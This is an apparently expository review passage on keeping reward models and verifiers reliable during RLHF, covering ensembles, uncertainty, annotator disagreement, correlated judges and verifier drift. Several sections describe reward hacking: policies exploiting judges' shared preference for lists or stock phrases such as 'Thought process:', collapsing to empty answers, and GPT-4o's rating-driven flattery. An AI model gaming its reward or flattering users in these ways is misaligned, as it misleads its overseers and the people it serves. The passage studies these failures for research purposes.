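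Several methods try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, without buying new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which calls repeated human labelling often intractable, adapts the reward model to the policy's new, unlabelled responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes, and argues that without such a correction even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and retrains only a small added part. These methods make better use of existing judgements but add no new ones. For example, if the old data contain no summaries of twice the normal length, reweighting those data cannot add information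 about how people would judge such summaries.

New labels can also cost much less than the four-round experiment suggests. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small output networks on top of the reward model predicted which response in each pair people would prefer. The algorithm then requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000, and the extra networks added less than 5% to the number of parameters. They also tried retraining from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. Retraining more often is known to work better, but each retraining takes more computation than the last.

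The tenfold saving comes from both the constant updates and the choice of pairs. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for people, both supplying the labels and judging the final policies, so the experiment couldn't reveal an error in that model. Similarly, new labels from real people correct a shared error only if those people don't make it too. The users whose thumbs-up ratings encouraged GPT-4o's flattery evidently made the same error as the reward models.

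The 100 output networks all use the same underlying features, so they may all make the same error without triggering a request for a label. Labeling a few randomly chosen pairs would test for such errors. Once half of a policy's responses are lists, half of all random pairs contain one list and one response in another format. A hundred random comparisons would then include about 50 between a list and another format, enough to estimate how often people prefer the list with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This would work even if every reward model gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

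## Telling an error from a real conflict between aims

Suppose someone asks how to come off a sleeping pill they have taken every night for a year. One response gives a detailed schedule for reducing the dose. The other warns against stopping suddenly and tells the person to see a doctor.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.8 |

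The low safety score may be an error. Perhaps the schedule is the one most doctors would give, and the safety model has learned to mark down any response that lists doses. An accurate score might then be 0.9, which would make the detailed answer better on both aims. But both scores may be right, because the schedule would help most people, while a few would get dangerous withdrawal symptoms if they followed it without a doctor's supervision.

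The next table shows the results of applying four rules to these scores. The reliability weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, as a developer might choose after seeing the safety model make mistakes on medical questions.

| Rule | Detailed | Cautious | If the safety score is wrong | If both scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | Favours the worse answer | Trades the aims one for one |
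| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | Favours the worse answer | Compares one answer's safety with the other's helpfulness |
| Reliability weights | 0.76 | 0.48 | Favours the better answer | Discounts a real danger |
| Conflict filter | No update | No update | Misses the better answer | Leaves the trade-off undecided |

Reliability weights work best if the safety score is wrong, but they can do the most harm if it is right. An accurate safety model would keep its weight if the developer checked it against safety labels, but it could lose that weight if the developer estimated reliability from agreement between reward models. If four reward models measure helpfulness and one measures safety, the safety model will often be in the minority on questions like this one. If its estimated accuracy came out below 50%, its weight would be negative, and training would reward the policy for failing the safety check.

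Liu and colleagues' conflict filter discards any response with advantages of opposite signs. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what such a filter discards when a model learns to call software tools. With rewards for correctness and length, 23% of the discarded responses matched the annotated tool calls exactly, and with a third reward for format, 27% did. The filter's decisions also depended on which other responses were in the group. Enlarging the group from 4 responses to 64 changed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

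Some responses can be compared without settling the trade-off. Suppose a third response gives the same schedule but adds the symptoms that warrant calling a doctor, and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. It scores at least as high as the plain schedule on both measures and higher on one, which is called Pareto dominance. It should be preferred under either reading, as long as the safety model makes about the same error on both schedules. The filter would still discard all three responses. Xu and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten discarded responses dominated, or were dominated by, another in their group. Their method trains on these pairs, and they report that it outperformed GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO. But it doesn't rank the detailed and cautious answers against each other, because neither dominates.

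### Asking both judges the same question

A developer can have the helpfulness judge and the safety judge each rate the detailed answer on both aims. If both rate it as helpful but unsafe, their original scores differed because they measured different things, and the conflict is probably real. If one gives it 0.9 for safety and the other 0.2, at least one of them is wrong. This test is easy to run with prompted language models. A trained reward model scores only what it was trained to score, so the developer would have to train a second safety model, preferably on separate labels. Even judges that agree may both be wrong, for example if both treat every mention of a dose as dangerous.

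People often disagree even when they answer the same question. For HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical answers, physicians judged whether a response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 such judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

That figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error. There were about two judgements per case. If two physicians each make random mistakes 13% of the time, they will disagree on

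2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6%

of cases. But they would also disagree on 22.5% of cases if they never made a mistake and medical opinion was evenly divided on 45% of them.

### Lack of data and divided opinion

More training data can help to separate these explanations. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the judgements themselves and doesn't shrink. Suppose that each reward model in an ensemble predicts a probability p_k that a person will prefer the detailed answer, and that p̄ is the average prediction. The variance of a single human label then splits into two parts:

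p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the p_k + average of p_k(1 − p_k)

Disagreement between the reward models gives the epistemic part of the total uncertainty, and each model's own uncertainty gives the aleatoric part. Two ensembles can have the same total even if the models disagree in one and are individually uncertain in the other.

| Four models' predictions | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
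| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the reward models make confident predictions that contradict each other, so some of them are wrong, and more labels should bring their predictions closer. In the second row, they all predict an even split, and more labels might only confirm it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, points out that the usual Bradley–Terry set-up attributes all variation in labels to chance. It assumes each response has one fixed true score, so any uncertainty about that score is epistemic. As an ensemble gets more data on a question that divides people evenly, its members converge on a score gap of zero, and a variance penalty can't detect that people still disagree.

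The test is better at identifying errors than conflicts. If the two reward models disagree less as data accumulate, a lack of data was probably causing the disagreement. If they keep disagreeing, the aims may conflict, but the labels may also be consistently wrong. For example, if annotators mark every list of doses as unsafe, collecting more of their labels will make the safety model more confident in that mistake.

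### When people disagree too

A third test is whether human annotators also disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They left out pairs on which people had at most a slight preference. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five.

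The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Researchers who studied disagreements between annotators concluded that most reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is good evidence against treating every disagreement as noise, but the researchers inferred the causes themselves, and some are hard to classify. For example, one reader may choose a longer answer because they want one, while another may mistake length for quality.

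Reward models were bad at detecting the splits. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen pair on which people split as more divisive than a pair on which they agreed, where guessing gives 50%. Models with a single score, for which a small gap between scores was taken as the sign of a split, managed 40% to 49%. The best model, which predicted the whole spread of human ratings, reached 65%, which is still too inaccurate for deciding automatically which disagreements are errors.

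Prompted judges also treated divisive pairs much like other pairs. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed, about the same as the 73.1% where they agreed. When people were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who relied on this judge would mostly resolve conflicts between helpfulness and safety in favour of helpfulness, perhaps without knowing it.

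When few people label each item, a split may also come from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that when three people split two to one, the dissenter may have misread the post. Some people may also have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements of harm varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually across people, with no clear divide between good and bad annotators.

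Asking the same people again would help tell error from a real conflict. Suppose 100 people compare a detailed answer with a cautious one twice, and each time 50 choose the detailed one. If nobody changes their choice, the group is split between two stable, opposed views, but if half of them do, they may all be guessing. A dataset with one anonymous label per person looks the same in both cases.

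Mathematical results support this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no statistical estimator in a broad class can reliably recover how much the strength of a preference varies between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. Developers who want to tell conflict from noise should therefore record who gave each label, which takes almost no extra work. But a person can be consistently mistaken, so factual disputes, such as whether the schedule is medically standard, still need outside evidence.

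*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It discards logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of degree. For example, two people may prefer the same response, but one rates the rejected response "normal" and the other rates it "bad". This rule wouldn't help with the sleeping-pill question, where people may disagree about which answer is better.

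### What happens when developers pool the labels

Most reward models learn from everyone's labels at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the consequences of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the safer one.

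A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of being preferred to another. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank the detailed answer first, the cautious answer second and a flat refusal last. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the detailed answer last.

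| Response | Beats detailed | Beats cautious | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the cautious answer first, then the detailed one, then the refusal, an order that no annotator holds. If the dataset contained no refusals, the detailed answer would come first. The 60% who favour the detailed answer could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer a refusal to the cautious answer, which would lower the cautious answer's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have such an incentive to misreport.

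Borda counting also does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose 1 point of value from this information and 20% gain 50. Including it adds an average of 9.2 points per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score responses without it higher. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

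Pooling does less harm when the variation is random. If hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value under mild conditions. Careless mistakes may therefore leave the ranking unchanged, while a group that consistently wants something different can change it.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning (DPL). In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and learns by minimising

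−log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s²_chosen + s²_rejected))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A second, "categorical" version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something other than the response.

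They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data revealed the mixture, even though the method had no information about which question each label answered.

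The researchers also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. In the "risk-averse" rows, each response's score is the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
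| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from penalising responses with a wide range of predicted scores. Predicting the range did not help by itself. The penalty worked well here because the safe response was correct in every pair. On the sleeping-pill question, it would favour the cautious answer even if the safety labels were wrong.

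DPL also can't tell an error from a conflict, because its definition of hidden context includes irrational and noisy judgements. Random labelling mistakes would lower r² too. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the mean-and-variance method on natural disagreements, it scored only 55% and 57% on their test of detecting splits.

### Using these tests during training

Siththaranjan et al. and Zhang et al. evaluated their reward models on fixed responses and trained no policy. The physicians also judged responses collected in advance. A policy generates new responses during training, and an uncertainty estimate that works on the fixed responses may fail on the new ones.

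In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how uncertainty responds to both reversed labels and unfamiliar text. Their reward model, PURM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, and measures uncertainty by how much that distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They kept the data fixed and reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, law and foreign-language text than on the kind of chat PURM was trained on. Ensembles showed neither pattern clearly.

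They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, subtracting ten times the uncertainty from the reward. Its best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for policies trained with a standard reward model and 50.3% for those trained with the best ensemble rule. Its performance also kept improving for longer.

This is useful evidence that uncertainty can help during training, but it doesn't show that PURM distinguishes the causes of that uncertainty. Contradictory labels and unfamiliar text both raise the same number and reduce the policy's reward. The overlap measure can also make an inflated score look more certain than an ordinary one. If every prediction has a standard deviation of 1, two typical scores overlap completely, but a score 3 points higher overlaps with a typical score by only 0.32. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures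 ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement separately, but then combines them into a single discount.

*AERO* (2026) separates the two during policy training to decide which pairs of responses are worth labelling. It measures uncertainty with entropy and treats the average entropy of the ensemble members' individual predictions as ambiguity that would remain under any one model. Subtracting this from the entropy of their average prediction leaves the part due to disagreement between the members. For the two ensembles in the earlier table, that part is 0.71 bits when the models contradict each other and zero when they all predict an even split. AERO matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with through much of training.

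Filtering out ambiguous pairs saves labels for cases where they can correct the reward model, but it doesn't settle the ambiguous ones. If people are evenly divided over the sleeping-pill answers, AERO's estimate would correctly indicate that another label would help little, and the developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for a more helpful answer.

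## Whether reliability can be estimated and stays valid during training

Reliability weights can mislead if the developer ignores how far the judges' mistakes overlap.

Suppose that a judge with 90% accuracy passes a response and two judges with 80% accuracy fail it, and that half of all responses are good. If the three judges' errors are independent, the odds that the response is good are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.56

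which is a probability of 36%, so the response should fail. If the two weaker judges are copies of each other, the second copy's verdict adds no information. One factor of 0.2/0.8 drops out, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability is 69%.

Partial copying can also change the result. Suppose the third judge copies the second judge's verdict some of the time and judges independently otherwise. If it copies more than 22% of the time, the response is more likely to be good than bad. The copying rate equals the correlation between the two judges' errors.

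Estimating the accuracies without labels makes this worse, because the estimate treats the copies' perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy. The three-judge calculation would estimate the accuracy of both copies at 100% and that of the best judge at 74%.

### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of real judges overlap. Nine language models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct.

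Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. (The arithmetic is the same as in Afrin and Shihab's split between shared and separate errors.) On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

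All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%.

Using models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

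Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the items were the ones the hundred people disagreed on most. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where each comparison has a fixed answer.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others.

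| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene weights, no labels | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Nine independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. The two weighting methods in the table closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulation. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation.

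That conclusion is too strong for these results. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so weighting votes by accuracy made the heaviest vote count only 11% more than the lightest. That difference is too small to overturn a one-vote lead, so the weights could only break ties. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed between 33% and 46% of the gap on the other three datasets. Identifying the best judge requires labels, as did computing the accuracy weights.

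The effective-votes formula describes a plain average. It limits every possible weighting only if the judges are interchangeable, but here the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli tried weights that account for these correlations. They closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI, so they may be too unstable to rely on.

### Why weighting helped more elsewhere

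Weighting brought much larger gains in Weaver, where the verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points on the same task. Kohli's judges differed in accuracy by 7.4 points on MNLI, so there was little for weighting to correct. Weaver also mixed reward models with prompted language models, which may have made its errors more varied.

The tasks also differ in that Weaver only has to rank one correct response first, while Kohli's judges had to be right about every item. Policy training is closer to Kohli's task in this respect, because GRPO computes an advantage from every response's score.

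A developer can therefore expect weighting the reward models to help when some are much worse than others. When all of them are strong language models of similar accuracy, choosing the best one may work as well as any weighting and use less compute.

### Modelling the shared errors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate the errors that judges share and remove them. To see why this is sometimes possible, suppose that two judges respond to both quality, q, and length, l:

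judge 1 = q + 0.5 l
judge 2 = q + 1.0 l

Suppose judge 1's score is q + 0.5l and judge 2's is q + l, where q is quality and l is length. Their average is q + 0.75l, which still rewards length, but 2 × judge 1 − judge 2 equals q exactly. If each judge also makes independent random errors of equal variance, this combination has ten times the error variance of the average. If both judges rewarded length equally, no weights could remove length and keep quality.

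CARE estimates such a structure from the scores alone. It inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into two parts, one for direct links between particular pairs of judges and one for a few hidden factors that each affect many judges. CARE treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as shared sources of error, and weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor. A version for pass-or-fail and preference judgements sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent once the hidden factors are taken into account, and uses patterns across all three groups.

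The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its error was 3% to 25% below that of the best alternative. The paper's headline figure of 26.8% is a comparison with majority voting, which suits numerical scores poorly. The version of CARE for pass-or-fail and preference judgements beat every older method, including Dawid–Skene, on five of the other six datasets. The version for numerical scores did worse than a majority vote on three of those six.

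CARE also partly protected against stock phrases that cause many judges to make the same mistake. A majority vote accepted 67% of wrong answers that used "Thought process:", while CARE accepted none. For wrong answers that used "Step by step", the majority vote accepted 57% and CARE accepted 39%.

CARE assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. Policy training could break this assumption. If a policy has begun to exploit the judges' shared preference for lists, its responses may differ more in format than in quality, and CARE would then treat format as quality. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality.

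Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other weightings, but did not test any such method. Zhao and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with the best single judge, the comparison that mattered most in Kohli's study. *Checking the Checkers* lists the disagreement as unresolved and adds that neither approach has been tested in reinforcement learning.

### How reliability changes as the policy learns

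Even a perfect estimate of reliability applies only to the responses on which the developer measured it. Suppose a reward model judges 95% of ordinary responses correctly but passes any response that contains a certain phrase. Responses with the phrase are all wrong, and they make up 1% of the starting policy's responses. The reward model's measured accuracy is then about 94%. Once half of the policy's responses contain the phrase, the reward model's accuracy is about 48%. Giving the reward model a large weight because of its initial accuracy would also increase the reward for using the phrase.

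Reliability can also fall without such a trick, because better policies make subtler mistakes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. If Qwen2.5-72B passes 90% of correct solutions in both cases, a pass raises the log-odds that a solution is correct by 1.03 for the weaker model and 0.08 for the stronger one. A weight set for the weaker model would then be about thirteen times too large for the stronger one.

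These were separate models, not one policy at different stages of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked judges during training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, got worse on both medical and science questions. In science, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects.

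The judge that agreed more often with a reference panel before training (92% against 83% on medical criteria) also remained more reliable during training, so accuracy measured beforehand was a useful guide in this case. But the early measurement didn't show that only one judge would deteriorate. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

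Some verifiers stay reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics using a 26-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled responses from other models, then left the adjustment fixed. Over 25,600 responses during training, the probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 7 percentage points. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly as much as when the answer key provided the reward.

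The run lasted only 100 steps, the judge was far larger than the policy, and the researchers work for the company that makes the judge. When they trained only on problems that the starting policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident: it gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. *Checking the Checkers* describes another stable case, in which faulty unit tests wrongly passed no more programs after 800 steps than at the start. Drift seems to depend on whether the policy can find and repeat the kind of response that causes the errors.

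### When a better policy makes a verifier look worse

Regular checks would catch a decline in reliability, but a badly designed check can indicate one that hasn't happened. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies verifiers that each check one condition of success. For example, a mathematical answer might have to be both correct and in the required format, and one verifier might check only the format. The developer audits this verifier by comparing its scores with overall success on the policy's latest responses.

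The audit measures AUC, the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Let q be the share of failures that already meet the verifier's own condition. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC against failures that break the verifier's condition and A_cross is the AUC against failures that meet it. A perfect format checker has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because it can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one in the same format. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls as the policy learns the format.

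The researchers observed this fall with learned verifiers in two tasks. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Task and condition | Responses meeting the condition | Full successes | Verifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine design, feasibility | 26%, 87% | 2.6%, 9.5% | 0.80, 0.51 |
| School mathematics, format | 42%, 98% | 30%, 65% | 0.92, 0.51 |

Both verifiers could still detect violations of their own conditions almost perfectly, even though they seemed to have become nearly useless. A perfect checker's AUC fell about as much as theirs, from 0.83 to 0.52 for engine design and from 0.92 to 0.52 for mathematics.

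If developers set reliability weights from such an audit, they would reduce the weight of a sound verifier because the policy had learned to satisfy it, and the policy might then stop satisfying it. The audit can also favour a worse verifier. In a test on emotions in text, a verifier for one emotion had an AUC of 0.68 on its own question and 0.44 in the audit. Mixing in scores for a second emotion lowered its AUC on its own question to 0.57 but raised its audit AUC to 0.68.

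Retraining a verifier after a bad audit can make it worse. In a third task, language models designed programs to process heart recordings, and a verifier checked that the programs stayed within limits on time and memory. The original verifier separated valid from invalid programs perfectly (AUC 1.00). Cieślak and Łubiński retrained it on the improved policy's outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUC on the earlier policy's programs dropped to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision trees. When they used the retrained verifier to help choose programs, more of the programs broke the limits.

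Labels for the verifier's own condition prevented most of the damage, but in one of the four set-ups the AUC still fell to 0.77 because the improved policy produced so few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of outputs from the earlier policy kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining on labels from every round worked best.

The formula for the AUC is exact, so the audit problem is certain to arise under these conditions. The evidence on retraining is more limited, because the verifiers were small and nobody trained a policy with them afterwards. Cieślak and Łubiński also predicted that retraining would improve the audit result for one of the two language models, but it didn't.

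### Measuring reliability again during training

A useful check of a reward model needs labels for that model's own aim and enough examples of the failures it is supposed to catch. These examples get scarce as the policy improves. If only 4% of failures break the format, a developer would have to examine about 1,250 failures to find 50 that do. Developers can keep old failures and score them again with almost no effort, but they also need new responses, because old failures can't reveal new ways of fooling a reward model.

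The new responses should come from many prompts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the errors of rule-based verifiers on about 25,000 groups of eight answers to the same mathematics question, and found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on two answers from one group. By the effective-votes formula, eight answers to one question therefore give about as much information about the verifier's error rate as 1.7 answers to different questions. Labelling eight responses to each of 100 prompts is equivalent to collecting about 170 independent labels. If the true error rate is 20%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 800 responses to 800 different prompts.

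Xin points out that some of this correlation may come from question difficulty rather than the verifier, but labels should cover many prompts in either case. Using more verifiers would not help, because the overlap comes from the responses.

About 100 labelled responses are enough to distinguish an 80% accurate reward model from a 90% accurate one, because the difference is about two standard errors. Checking five kinds of prompt this way every 50 steps of a 1,000-step run would take 10,000 labels. The same labels can test every reward model with the same aim, but different aims, such as helpfulness and safety, would need separate labels.

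A check of 100 random responses could easily miss an early exploit. If a phrase appears in 1% of responses, the sample has a 37% chance of not including it. A policy can also change quickly. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which half of the runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

The review also describes a study in which Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty checker with a trusted one at regular intervals. Using the trusted checker every tenth step allowed runs that would have stalled to improve slowly, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Updating the weight given to each reward model might need fewer labels, because a single check that exposes a faulty model reduces its influence on all later steps.

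Developers can also get more out of old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies the importance of each old comparison by

[π(y₁) × π(y₂)] / [π₀(y₁) × π₀(y₂)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give the two responses. The paper uses these factors to retrain a reward model, but they could equally be used to estimate each reward model's current accuracy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy has moved far. If 10 of 1,000 old comparisons involve a kind of response that now makes up half of the policy's output, those 10 labels determine half of the estimate. Raising the factors to a power below 1 makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the starting policy.

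*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that needs no labels. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's scores. A developer could use the gap to decide when to buy labels, but it doesn't identify which reward model has failed.

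### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train copies of one policy with the same reward models under three weighting schemes: equal weights, weights fixed before training using labelled responses, and weights that developers update from new labels during training. The final comparison would use labels not used to train any of the reward models, such as exact answers to mathematics problems or new human judgements.

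Each copy should have the same number of labels, because updating the weights might otherwise give better results only by using more information. The equal-weights run could use its labels to retrain the reward models. The reward models should differ in accuracy, and at least one should have a flaw that the policy can learn to exploit. Another run with only the best reward model would test whether Kohli's result also holds during training.

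If fixed weights do best at first and then fall behind, the estimates are going out of date. If neither fixed nor updated weights beat equal ones, the problem is more likely to be shared errors or poor estimates.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. LASeR updates its choice of reward model during training, but it learns from the policy's training loss rather than from labels. *JudgePanel* reports that weights that change during training beat fixed ones in reinforcement learning. Its rule quickly raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its target and slowly lowers it when the reward is above. This might limit the harm from a reward model that scores too high, but it would give more weight to one that wrongly fails good responses. *SPARD* (2026) shifts weight towards rewards on which the policy is improving fast, which could include a reward the policy has just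 learned to exploit.

*MetaRubric* (2026) already includes part of what the experiment needs. At the end of each training stage, a separate grading pass, independent of the training reward, checks a sample of the policy's responses against the rubric. The method then gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails. Comparing the grading results with the training judge's verdicts would show where the two disagree. Trusted labels on the responses where they disagree, and on a random sample of the others, would give an estimate of the judge's current reliability.
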